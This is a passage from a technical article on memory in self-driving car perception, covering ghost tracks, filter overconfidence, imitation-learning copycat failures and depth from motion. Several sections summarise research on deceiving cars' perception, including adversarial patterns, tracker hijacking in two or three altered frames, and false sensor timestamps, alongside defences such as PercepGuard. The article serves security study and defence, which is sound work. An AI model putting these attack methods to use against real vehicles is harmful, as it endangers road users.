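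Ghosts can come from repeated reflections, from tracks that outlive their objects, or from an occupancy grid that has accumulated too much confidence. The best evidence that an object is a ghost is a lidar pulse that passes through its supposed position and returns from something further away. But a real wire fence also lets most pulses through. If each pulse has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all pass is 33% for five pulses and 1% for twenty. The software therefore needs many pulses before it deletes an object, and collecting them takes longer for distant objects because fewer pulses reach them.

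Another remedy is to wait before reacting. Uber added its one-second wait because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the wait used up about 19 of the 22 metres that remained. After removing the wait, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (11 metres a second). Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs only about 9 metres to stop, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

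Early tracking also makes ghosts less disruptive. If a car travelling at 20 metres a second detects a doubtful object 74 metres ahead, it can brake gently at first and release the brakes if the object turns out not to exist. If it waits until the object is 22 metres away, it has to brake at about 9 metres per second squared, whether the object is a ghost or a person.

### Overconfident estimates

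An overconfident filter underweights new readings and may reject correct ones, which can turn an inaccurate track into a lost one. Engineers can check for this by comparing each reading with the prediction:

ratio = (reading − prediction)² / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

If the stated variances are right, this ratio averages 1. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the average over 30 readings should fall between about 0.6 and 1.6 in 95% of cases. In the earlier fog example, the prediction variance is 4 and the sensor reports a variance of 1 when the real value is 16. The first ratio should then average (4 + 16) / (4 + 1) = 4, so one second of readings at 30 frames a second would usually reveal the problem.

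The check can miss an error that affects the prediction and the reading equally. If a camera points slightly to one side, each reading may agree with a prediction based on earlier readings from the same camera. To find that error, the software has to compare the camera's readings with those from another sensor or with the known position of a landmark.

The usual remedy is to assume that other road users are less predictable. As with a sensor's variance, overstating this uncertainty does less harm than understating it. In an earlier example, the sensor variance was 1, a car's unpredictable movements added 0.5 in each cycle, and the variance of the filter's estimate settled at 0.5. If engineers assume that the movements add 2 when the true figure is still 0.5, the actual variance settles at about 0.62. If they assume 0.5 when the true figure is 2, the actual variance settles at 1.0, while the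 filter still calculates it as 0.5.

### Contaminated learned memory

A learned memory usually has no stated variance to check. When a bad frame enters the memory, the network can pass on that frame's useless features, as happened when researchers fed black images to a mapping network.

Suppose a network keeps 90% of its memory in each cycle and takes 10% from the new frame. If glare has filled the memory with useless features, the network needs 22 good frames to reduce their share to a tenth. If it keeps only 50%, it needs four. But faster forgetting also removes information about a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, so no single rate suits both cases.

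One way to detect contamination is to run a second copy of the network without memory and compare the two copies' outputs for areas in plain view. This roughly doubles the computation, and a disagreement doesn't show which copy is right. Clearing the memory removes the bad features, but it also erases the record of every hidden road user, repeating the loss of stored information in the Tempe failure.

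RCT-AD instead adjusts its memory according to the quality of each frame. It gives the frame's features a reliability score between 0 and 1, from five measures that each run from 0 to 1:

R = 0.25 × overlap with the previous frame + 0.30 × detection confidence + 0.15 × certainty of the labels + 0.20 × stability of tracked objects + 0.10 × image quality

If R is at least 0.85, the network stores the features in a memory that holds up to six frames. Otherwise, it corrects the most reliable stored frame for the car's own movement and blends it with the current one:

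repaired features = λ × current + (1 − λ) × stored, where λ = R(current) / (R(current) + R(stored))

If the current frame scores 0.4 and the stored one 0.9, λ is 0.31, so about two-thirds of the result comes from memory. The network then scores the result and repeats the repair if the score is below 0.85. If the score is still too low after a set number of attempts, the network uses the stored frame alone.

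Dey and colleagues tested the two parts of this design on the smaller version of their network. They used the same score that Xie and colleagues used for missing frames and cameras, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reliability check | Memory | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 52.0 |
| No | Yes | 48.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 55.6 |

Adding the reliability check to a network with memory raised its score by 7.5 points. The test has no result for a network with neither memory nor the check, so it doesn't show whether unchecked memory was worse than no memory. In the larger version, adding the check raised the score by only 2.7 points, from 58.8 to 61.5, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

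The smaller network's score depended heavily on the threshold. It was 48.6 at 0.65, hardly better than without the check, then rose to 51.1 at 0.75 and 55.6 at 0.85. Since 0.85 was the highest threshold tested, a stricter one might do better.

These results come from ordinary recorded drives. Dey and colleagues did not test the network on images with controlled levels of damage, and their planning tests were open-loop. The scoring formula would probably keep black images out of memory, because an image with zero detection confidence and zero image quality could score at most 0.60, even if it matched the previous one perfectly.

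The formula could also penalize a clear image of a sudden event, because 0.45 of the score measures agreement with the past. Suppose a pedestrian lands in front of the car and the two measures of agreement fall to 0.6, while the other three are perfect. The frame then scores 0.82, just below the threshold. If the best stored frame scores 0.9, slightly more than half of the repaired features come from before the pedestrian arrived.

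The stored frame may also be out of date, because the network retrieves the most reliable frame rather than the most recent. The older the frame, the further a moving van's stored features lag behind its real position.

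## Does memory make a car harder or easier to deceive?

Memory protects a car against brief deception, because a track survives a few missed or false detections. But false information that gets into a track or a learned memory can keep influencing the car after the attack has stopped.

Most attacks that researchers study use adversarial patterns, which are designed to make a neural network misread an image. An attacker can print such a pattern, show it on a screen or add it to the image data.

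### Hiding an object and hijacking its track

If an attacker makes the detector miss the car ahead for one frame, the tracker predicts where that car should be. A tracker with a reserved age of 60 frames deletes the track only after the attack succeeds 60 times in a row. Jia and colleagues concluded that this takes a success rate above 98% per frame, and the best road test they cite had reached 72%. At 72%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be about 3 in a billion if frames were independent. The real chance is higher, since a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

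Deleting the track is difficult, but an attacker may not need to. If the car ahead brakes hard while hidden, its predicted position can be wrong by metres within a second, even though the track still exists.

Tracker hijacking needs far fewer frames. The attacker makes the detector report the object slightly to one side of its true position, close enough for the tracker to accept the match. The Kalman filter treats the shift as movement and changes the track's velocity. When the detector reports the true position again, the track may have moved too far away to match the real object. The false track then continues until its reserved age runs out, and the real object has no track until it has been detected in enough frames to reach the hit count.

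Suppose the attack gives a parked car's track a sideways speed of 2 metres a second. If the tracker keeps the track for a reserved age of 2 seconds, the track moves 4 metres, enough to put it in the middle of the road, and the self-driving car may brake hard for it. An attacker could also make the car ahead appear to leave the lane.

In Jia and colleagues' tests, hijacking took two to three altered frames on average. Altering three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for hiding alone. Altering one frame succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on the filter's setting for measurement noise.

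The researchers tried several settings for the tracker's thresholds. The table shows what two of them imply at 30 frames a second:

| | Reserved age 60, hit count 6 | Reserved age 5, hit count 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames an attacker must hide an object to delete its track | 60 | 5 |
| How long a hijacked track can last | 2 s | 0.17 s |
| Minimum time the real object lacks a track | 0.2 s | 0.07 s |

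A shorter reserved age limits the damage from hijacking but makes hiding an object much easier. Hijacking still took only two to three frames, so changing these thresholds can't solve both problems.

The test set was small and favourable to the attack. The researchers sampled 100 driving clips at random, then picked 20 that suited their two scenarios. They altered the recorded images digitally, with full knowledge of the detector, and counted an attack as successful when the real object no longer matched any track. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often a real car would brake or crash.

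*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) points out that AttrackZone, a later hijacking method that works in the physical world, applies only to certain single-object trackers. Its effect on cars, which track many objects at once, is therefore unknown.

### Sustained attacks on trackers

Both older and newer trackers that use Kalman filters are vulnerable to a sustained attack. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in the CARLA simulator, two from 2016–2017 and two from 2023, attacking 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. Its main score, HOTA, combines how accurately a tracker detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With the YOLOv3 detector, the four trackers' scores fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With the newer YOLOv4, they fell to 25–27%.

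This attack filled the images with false objects instead of hiding real ones. In the worst case, the tracker made almost nine times as many errors as there were real objects. A hit count filters out false detections that last a frame or two, but it does little against an attack that lasts ten seconds.

Tracking was largely unaffected in the first frames. This is weak evidence that memory resisted the attack, because the attack software refined its pattern by one step per frame and produced few false objects at first.

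Wu and colleagues also tried using a single pattern for every image, which would be easier for an attacker than computing a new one for each frame. It did less damage, and most of the false objects it produced were birds or chairs, depending on the detector. A system that tracks only vehicles would discard them.

### Attacks on learned memory

Some neural trackers carry queries from frame to frame, much as StreamPETR does. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues attacked five such trackers in two ways. One creates false objects that take up the tracker's limited queries, leaving too few for real objects. The other corrupts the stored features, so the tracker no longer recognises an object it was following.

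In one example, altering a single frame caused the tracker MeMOTR to lose every pedestrian in the next frame. It did not start new tracks until 15 frames after the attack, or half a second at 30 frames a second, although all the later images were clean. A conventional tracker with a reserved age of 60 frames would have kept all its tracks through one frame without detections.

The table gives MeMOTR's HOTA scores on videos of dense crowds:

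| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Daedalus, an older attack that creates false detections | 62.5% |
| Hijacking, designed for Kalman filters | 57.2% |
| Corrupting the learned memory | 37.7% |

MeMOTR's memory filtered out much of the effect of ordinary false detections, but an attack designed for that memory did over four times as much damage as the Daedalus attack. The pattern did not hold for MOTRv2. On the same videos, Daedalus reduced its score from 59.6% to 29.3%, about as much as the strongest new attack did.

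The Kalman filter in a conventional tracker carries each object's estimated velocity from one frame to the next, which is why hijacking works. Bouzidi and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they argue that conventional trackers are better at limiting errors because they match detections afresh in each frame.

The researchers also simulated two ways of interfering with the camera itself, using sound to disturb its image stabiliser and electromagnetic signals to add coloured stripes. On the crowd videos, four trackers lost 5 to 8 points and the fifth lost 13 to 19. The researchers ran these attacks only in software, and the digital version needed full knowledge of the tracker and about three seconds of computing per frame. The videos showed pedestrians and the trackers did not control a vehicle, so the results show a weakness in this type of memory but not how a driving network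 would respond.

### Remembered traffic signs

Tests on ordinary cars show that some already remember traffic signs for much longer than a tracker would. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from major brands. They showed each parked car a stop sign or speed limit sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four still remembered the sign after 60 seconds, apparently storing its type and location until they had passed that location.

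This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches:

- An attack that hides the sign with 90% success each time has to succeed all ten times, and the chance of that is 35%.
- An attack that creates a false sign with only 10% success each time has to succeed just once, and the chance of that is 65%.

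The researchers found this memory while investigating why attacks on the cars had failed so often. They had first tested three published methods of hiding signs from cars with printed patches, and 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed. The other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked in all three runs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed, but their road tests don't establish this. No attack fooled the one car without such a memory, and the car that two attacks fooled had one. The carmakers' software is secret, so the attackers had to design their patches using other detectors, which alone could explain many of the failures. The tests did not include false signs, so the evidence that memory makes those easier to plant comes from the mathematics.

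### Genuine data with false timestamps

An attacker with access to the car's internal network can deceive it without altering any image. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes only the timestamps on sensor readings. Software that combines camera and lidar data uses those timestamps to decide which readings belong together, so a false one can cause it to pair a current image with an old lidar scan.

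A lidar delay of one frame reduced one detector's average precision for cars from 84.1% to 9.7%, and another's from 88.8% to 30.5%. The detectors often still detected a car but placed it where it had been earlier. They do not carry information from earlier frames, so removing a self-driving car's memory would not protect it from this attack.

A tracker that combined the two sensors was more sensitive to camera delays. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced the tracker's accuracy score by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced the score by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%. The 1.4% drop is not entirely reassuring, because equally late readings can match each other and still show an old scene. At ten frames a second, a five-frame delay would misplace an object approaching at 20 metres a second by 10 metres.

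In a simulator, the researchers also fed old lidar scans with new timestamps to Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They reproduced the timing attack on a bench with automotive network hardware, but not in a real vehicle.

### Using memory to detect an attack

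A scene model also gives software a history to check new readings against. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car* in 2023, checks whether an object moves as its class should. A recurrent network predicts the object's class using only the position and size of its bounding box over several frames. If the detector labels the object a person but the network classifies it as a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

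The check caught at least 99% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and falsely flagged 5% of genuine objects in recorded drives and 8% in simulation. It worked with five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their recordings had only five frames a second, so those five frames spanned 0.8 seconds of movement. Five frames from a faster camera would show much less movement and might not be enough.

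Attackers who know about the check can try to change the object's apparent movement as well as its label. Suppose one car is following another, both at 13 metres a second (30 mph). The car in front hardly moves in the image, so an attacker may only need to make its bounding box tall and narrow for it to pass as a person. If PercepGuard also uses the following car's speed, it can calculate that the supposed person is moving at 13 metres a second, which is too fast for someone on foot.

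The table shows how often it caught attackers who knew how it worked:

| What the attacker could alter | Data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| A patch covering 0.2% of the image | Recorded drives, no speed data | 99% |
| A patch covering 2% of the image | Recorded drives, no speed data | 86% |
| More than half of the image | Recorded drives, no speed data | 42% |
| A patch covering 2% of the image | Simulation, with speed data | 99% |
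| The same patch, and lidar | Simulation, with speed data | 98% |
| The same patch, and the car's speed sensor | Simulation, with speed data | 85% |
| The same patch, lidar and the speed sensor | Simulation, with speed data | 73% |

Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but the two figures come from different datasets, so part of the difference may have another cause. The last four rows are directly comparable, and they show that the check depends more on correct speed data than on correct lidar data.

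In physical tests, the researchers drove behind a truck that carried a screen, or projected images onto the truck. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the screen showed a person while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

A false alarm rate of 5% is too high for emergency braking. If one tracked object in a million is part of an attack, PercepGuard would raise about 50,000 false alarms for each real one. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that PercepGuard warn the planner of an anomaly rather than instruct it to ignore the object. PercepGuard also can't detect an attack that hides an object completely, because there is no track to examine. To catch that kind of attack, the software has to detect that a track has ended while the object should still be visible.

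*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) is a later defence against attacks on tracking. It reconstructs the parts of each object, matches them to the tracker's output and checks that they behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.29%. Attackers who knew about it needed alterations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers, which would make such attacks much less practical.

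Other checks look for objects that appear from nowhere. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects in a lidar scan with the objects the software would expect from earlier movement. A false car that appears in the middle of an empty road fails this test. But the paper leaves attacks lasting several frames to future work, and an attacker who can sustain a false object could make it drive in from the edge of the sensor's range.

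Software can also compare data from different sensors over time. *AD$^2$* (2026) looks for inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images. Shahriar and colleagues compared camera and lidar features across three consecutive messages to detect false timestamps. Given one attacked and one normal sequence, their detector would rate the attacked one as more suspicious 97% to 99% of the time if the delay was constant, but only 88% to 92% if it varied randomly. PercepGuard would probably miss replayed lidar scans, because the objects in them move as real objects do.

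### Independent and authentic readings

Repeated readings from one sensor provide limited protection against an attacker who controls what that sensor sees. Suppose a detector reports a real pedestrian in 90% of frames and, through random error, a nonexistent one in 1%. If frames are independent, five reports in a row are about 6 billion times more likely with a real pedestrian than without one. But if the chance that somebody has planted a pattern that fools the detector every time is one in a million, that ratio falls to about 590,000, and more frames from the same camera can't raise it.

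A second sensor can make the car harder to deceive if the same pattern doesn't fool both sensors. Two cameras with similar detectors may misread the same patch, whereas a lidar can measure the shape of the object the patch is attached to. A car that relies on memory therefore needs independent evidence, especially before it accepts a new object or a sudden change in one it already tracks.

It also needs a way to verify that its readings are authentic. Shahriar and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, sequence numbers that only increase, and timestamps from a hardware clock. A signature shows that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. A sequence number reveals when someone has resent an old reading. Without the hardware clock, an attacker who has taken over a sensor's software could sign a false time. The PercepGuard results suggest that the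 sensors that measure the car's own movement should have the same protection.

A car with a persistent scene model needs both authentication and independent sensors, since a false or delayed reading can affect its estimates long after it arrives. Authentication can't detect a deceptive pattern on the back of a truck, because the camera signs an accurate image of it, and independent sensors can't reliably detect an attacker on the network who delays all their readings equally.

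## Can a car drive well without memory?

A car that stores nothing about the scene cannot act on a stale position, a hijacked track or a contaminated memory. If its cameras deliver 30 images a second, interpreting each image on its own may seem simpler and safer than storing information from earlier ones.

### Brooks's argument

Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, made this case for robots in general. Early mobile robots such as Shakey and the Stanford Cart built a model of their surroundings, planned a path through it and followed that path. They were extremely slow and spent much of their computing time on perception and model-building. They also relied on their surroundings not changing. The Cart failed when shadows shifted with the sun and disrupted its estimate of its own position.

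Brooks's group at MIT instead built robots that kept checking their sensors. Their first robot, Allen, did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. Brooks summed up the principle as "The world is its own best model." He argued that a robot cannot obtain a complete internal model and can act competently without one.

Such a robot can respond to whatever is directly ahead without working out which object it is or tracking it over time. This is often enough for a car in motorway traffic. If radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, the car can keep its distance without knowing whether the same vehicle was there ten seconds ago, so confusing one vehicle with another would do no harm.

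Brooks allowed for some memory. He wrote that his systems "can certainly have state", and objected instead to a central model that takes the place of the world. A robot can rely on looking again only if it can see what it needs to and has time to respond. A slow robot in a laboratory can stop almost at once when someone appears, but a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 40 metres to stop.

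### Why history can mislead a network that copies drivers

Many driving networks learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to match what a driver did in the same situation. Past frames show how other road users are moving, which should help. But they also reveal what the driver was already doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the copycat problem with a car at a red light. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and shows the car waiting for 20 seconds, then driving for 10. A network that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one of the 300 frames, when the light turns green. It would score 99.7% on the recording but never set off on the road. Wen and colleagues expect this problem when a driver's successive actions are strongly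 correlated and the network can easily infer past actions from its input.

It is a form of causal confusion, in which a network learns to treat something that accompanies an action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see the dashboard. A warning light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores the pedestrian the driver was braking for.

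They also reproduce results from another group's driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks had the same design and received overhead images, but one also received the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989, but it drove much worse. It covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the other network, and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs. The added history described only the car's own movement, so the result is stronger evidence against remembering that movement than against remembering other road users.

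A network can have the same trouble without seeing any past frames. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive from a single camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the network learned not to accelerate when its speed was zero. They called this the inertia problem, and counted it as the cause of a failed drive if the car stood still without trying to move for at least the last eight seconds. Such failures became more common as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, because most of the extra hours showed ordinary driving.

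To reduce the problem, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This pushed it to pick up visual cues such as a clear road or a green light. Some cars still got stuck, but in a town and weather conditions not used in training, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

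### What history adds despite the copying

Wen and colleagues tested the copycat problem on six simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper. The networks could see the robots' joint positions but not their speeds. One network received a single frame and another received two. The table also includes scores for their remedy and for the expert the networks copied, and higher scores are better.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, with remedy | Expert |
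|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Two frames gave a higher average than one for five of the six robots, even without the remedy. But the networks were clearly copying their own previous actions. For the hopper, predicting the network's next action from its previous nine gave about one-eighth of the error that the same test gave for the expert. Some HalfCheetah robots never started moving.

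A recurrent network did worse than the two-frame network on four robots and only slightly better on the other two. On Walker2D it scored 190, below the single-frame network. This is the most direct evidence here against persistent state, although none of the robots was a car and none had to remember a hidden object.

The remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the first network's internal features. The first network learns to choose the right action while making that prediction less accurate. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the training does not push the first to remove information that the two actions share. Wen and colleagues also added noise to the features so that the network would pass on less unneeded detail. Together these changes more than tripled the hopper's score, but they did not significantly improve results when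 the input was images, which are what a car's cameras supply.

Tests on recorded drives can hide all of this. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small network given only the car's own state, with no camera images, scored 7.31 out of 10 on the human ratings used for MindVLA-U1, while the best camera-based network in the paper scored 7.76. A planner can therefore get most of the score by continuing sensibly from its current motion.

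### Strong scores from single frames

Closed-loop tests are more demanding, because the car's actions determine what it sees next. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes a route but hits a pedestrian scores 50.

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drives from one camera image, the car's current speed and route directions. The model keeps no record of the scene, although the two conventional controllers that receive its plan may keep a running total of recent steering and speed errors. TransFuser v6, from Nguyen and colleagues, combines cameras, lidar and radar, and its listed inputs include no past frames. By contrast, UniAD and VAD, two well-known networks from 2023, carry scene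 features forward from earlier frames.

| Model | Past frames | Driving score | Routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Yes | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| UniAD | Yes | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| SimLingo | No | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| TransFuser v6 | None listed | 95.2 | 86.8% |

These scores show that a car can do very well on this benchmark without remembering the scene, but not that forgetting helps, because the models differ in many other ways. SimLingo and TransFuser v6 learned from better demonstrations than UniAD and VAD did. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes giving UniAD and VAD a new planning objective and output stage while leaving the rest of each network unchanged. UniAD's score rose by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7, to about 75 each, so most of their gap to SimLingo was not due to memory.

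Comparing scores from different papers also requires care. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) points out that researchers score Bench2Drive under two protocols, and that the same model scores higher under the one that doesn't penalize slow driving.

### Does the benchmark require memory?

Each Bench2Drive route is about 150 metres long and contains exactly one dangerous situation, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). At 10 metres a second, a route takes about 15 seconds, so the car has little chance to see something, lose sight of it and later need to remember it.

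The program that taught TransFuser v6 provides a rough check on whether driving requires memory. It drives by rules, using exact positions from the simulator. Nguyen and colleagues restricted it to road users within the student's camera view, so that it would not brake for anyone the student could not see. It still completed 96.6% of the routes without an infraction. If many routes required the car to remember road users who had gone out of view, the program should have failed more of them. Because it received exact speeds, though, the result doesn't show whether a car needs past frames to estimate motion.

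Restricting the teacher also affects what the student can learn. A pedestrian who walked out of view a second ago no longer influences the teacher's driving, so its demonstrations contain few examples in which remembering that pedestrian would help. This restriction makes sense for a student without memory. Together with more cautious braking, it raised an earlier version's score from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, and from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with routes of about 2 kilometres.

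The results are different in tests designed around hidden road users. In the ReasonNet experiments, also in CARLA, memory nearly tripled the success rate in scenes where a pedestrian walked behind parked cars and then stepped out.

Longer routes are harder for every model. On Longest6 v2, TransFuser v6 scored 62 and SimLingo 22, while the teacher scored 73. HiP-AD, a camera-only model, scored 86.8 on Bench2Drive but 7 on Longest6 v2. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which multiplies penalties. Three collisions with vehicles reduce a completed route's score to 22, whether the route is 150 metres or 2 kilometres long, and a longer route gives a car more chances to collide. Nobody has published scores for TransFuser v6 with and without a memory of the scene on these routes, so the remaining gap to the teacher could have several causes.

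### What a single frame can contain

Radar and frequency-modulated lidar measure speed directly, which weakens the argument that a car needs memory to estimate it. This type of lidar sends out a continuous laser beam instead of pulses, and movement towards or away from the sensor changes the frequency of the returning light. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, an object approaching at 10 metres a second shifts the frequency by about 13 megahertz, which the sensor can convert into a speed within a single frame.

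But if a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side walks straight across the road at 1.4 metres a second, either sensor measures only 0.2 metres a second. The car then needs a second frame, or has to estimate the pedestrian's motion from their posture.

A car without memory can also leave more room. Nguyen and colleagues changed the teacher to brake near visible hazards instead of relying on exact speeds, and to drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When turning across oncoming traffic, the teacher treated other vehicles as larger than they were. The student could copy these habits without estimating speeds precisely.

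Adding radar to the cameras raised TransFuser v6's score on Bench2Drive from 91.6 to 94.2. But adding lidar, which in this simulator measured positions but not speeds, raised it to 94.7. The gain from radar may therefore have come from better position data.

But no single frame shows the pedestrian behind the van, so a car without memory can respond only to the van or to another driver braking.

### Training a network not to copy itself

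If copying comes from the way networks learn, engineers may be able to keep the history and change the training. A general method called DAgger lets the network act and asks an expert what it should have done at each point. In Wen and colleagues' tests on Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, DAgger scored 2,170 with 1,000 expert answers, while their own remedy scored 1,296. But asking a human driver to correct thousands of mistakes is expensive.

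The company comma.ai, which develops the driver assistance system openpilot, replaced the expert with a generative world model. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a network that receives image features from the last two seconds. The training repeats these steps:

1. The world model receives two seconds of a recorded drive, along with one second from later in the same drive.
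2. The driving network chooses an action, and the world model generates the image that would follow.
3. A planner inside the world model, which has access to where the human driver ended up, calculates a path back to that point.
4. The driving network learns to choose the planner's action using only past information.

The method was meant to stop small errors from building up, but it should also discourage copying. If the network has drifted left, its recent history shows that drift, while the correct action is to steer right.

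Goff and colleagues compared this with training on recordings alone, and with a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint. They then tested the networks in a separate simulator:

| Training | Error on recorded drives | Lane-keeping tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Shifted images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
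| Generative world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

As in the *Grand Theft Auto* experiment, the network with the lowest error on recordings was by far the worst driver. Both simulators worked about equally well, so the benefit seems to come from letting a network practise with the consequences of its own actions, not from the generative model in particular. Both networks trained in simulators also steered real cars for about 500 openpilot users.

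This is good evidence that a network with a two-second history can learn to steer well. It is weaker evidence about the copycat problem, because conventional cruise control handled the speed, and failing to set off at a green light is a speed error. The tests also didn't include a network without the history for comparison.

Later work on openpilot leaves the same gap. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that five rounds of closed-loop training raised the score by 0.142 across 433 simulated scenes, and that emptying the model's "route memory" lowered the score by 0.042, mainly because the car left its route more often. The system still relied on a separate limit for the vehicle ahead, without which the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76.

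*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that, apart from resource-intensive methods such as DAgger, inertia, copying and similar problems have each needed their own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Engineers who add history to an imitation-trained network should therefore use closed-loop tests to check that the car still starts, stops and changes course when it should.

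### When a car can do without memory

A car can manage without a memory of the scene if four conditions hold:

- It can see every relevant road user when it has to respond, or it drives slowly enough to stop for anyone who might be hidden.
- It can measure the speeds it needs within one frame, or leave enough room not to need them.
- Its detector rarely misses an object for more than a few frames in a row.
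- Signs, lane arrows and rights of way are visible when they matter, or a stored map contains them.

A shuttle on a private road could meet all four. At 10 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within 2.2 metres. With the same reaction time and braking, a car at 50 km/h needs 26 metres, which is too far on a street lined with parked vans.

Isolated misses do little harm even at higher speeds, but during two seconds of glare, a car travelling at 20 metres a second would cover 40 metres with no record of what was ahead.

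Some traffic rules depend on past events. At an American four-way stop, the driver who arrives first goes first. Neither the current frame nor a map shows the order of arrival, so a car without memory would have to wait for the others or guess.

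## Can a persistent scene model replace lidar, radar or extra cameras?

Memory lets software get more out of each sensor, because a series of images contains information about distance and speed that a single image lacks. If cameras and memory could supply both, a car might not need lidar or radar. Tesla builds its cars on that assumption. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, its approach is cheaper than its rivals' but far from the industry consensus.

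### Depth from a moving camera

As a car drives forward, stationary objects drift outwards in the image, away from the point the car is heading towards. Near objects drift faster than distant ones, so software that knows how far the car has moved can convert the drift into a distance. Write x for an object's offset from the heading point in the first image, B for the distance the car has travelled since then, and s for the outward shift. The distance still to go is:

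Z = x × B / s

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second has a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A post 50 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side appears 60 pixels from the heading point. A tenth of a second later, the car has moved 2 metres and the post appears at 62.5 pixels. From that 2.5-pixel shift, the software can calculate that the post is now 60 × 2 / 2.5 = 48 metres away. The table shows how far off this distance can be if the software mismeasures the shift by up to half a pixel.

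| Post's distance to the side | Estimate after 0.1 s (true distance 48 m) | Estimate after 1 s (true distance 30 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 40 to 60 m | 29.6 to 30.4 m |
| 0.3 m | 16 m or more | 27 to 34 m |
| 0 m | None | None |

Remembering the post's position for a full second makes the distance estimate accurate enough for driving, but the car travels 20 metres in that time. Only 30 metres then remain, and the car needs 40 to stop from this speed. A lidar would have measured the distance on its first sweep.

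The method is weakest straight ahead, where the car most needs it. An obstacle there has width, so its edges still spread apart in the image as the car approaches, but the edges of a box 0.6 metres wide are only 0.3 metres from the centre, as in the table's second row.

Moving objects cause a different error, because the formula attributes all the drift to the car's own movement. For something travelling along the same road:

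estimated distance = true distance × car's speed / closing speed

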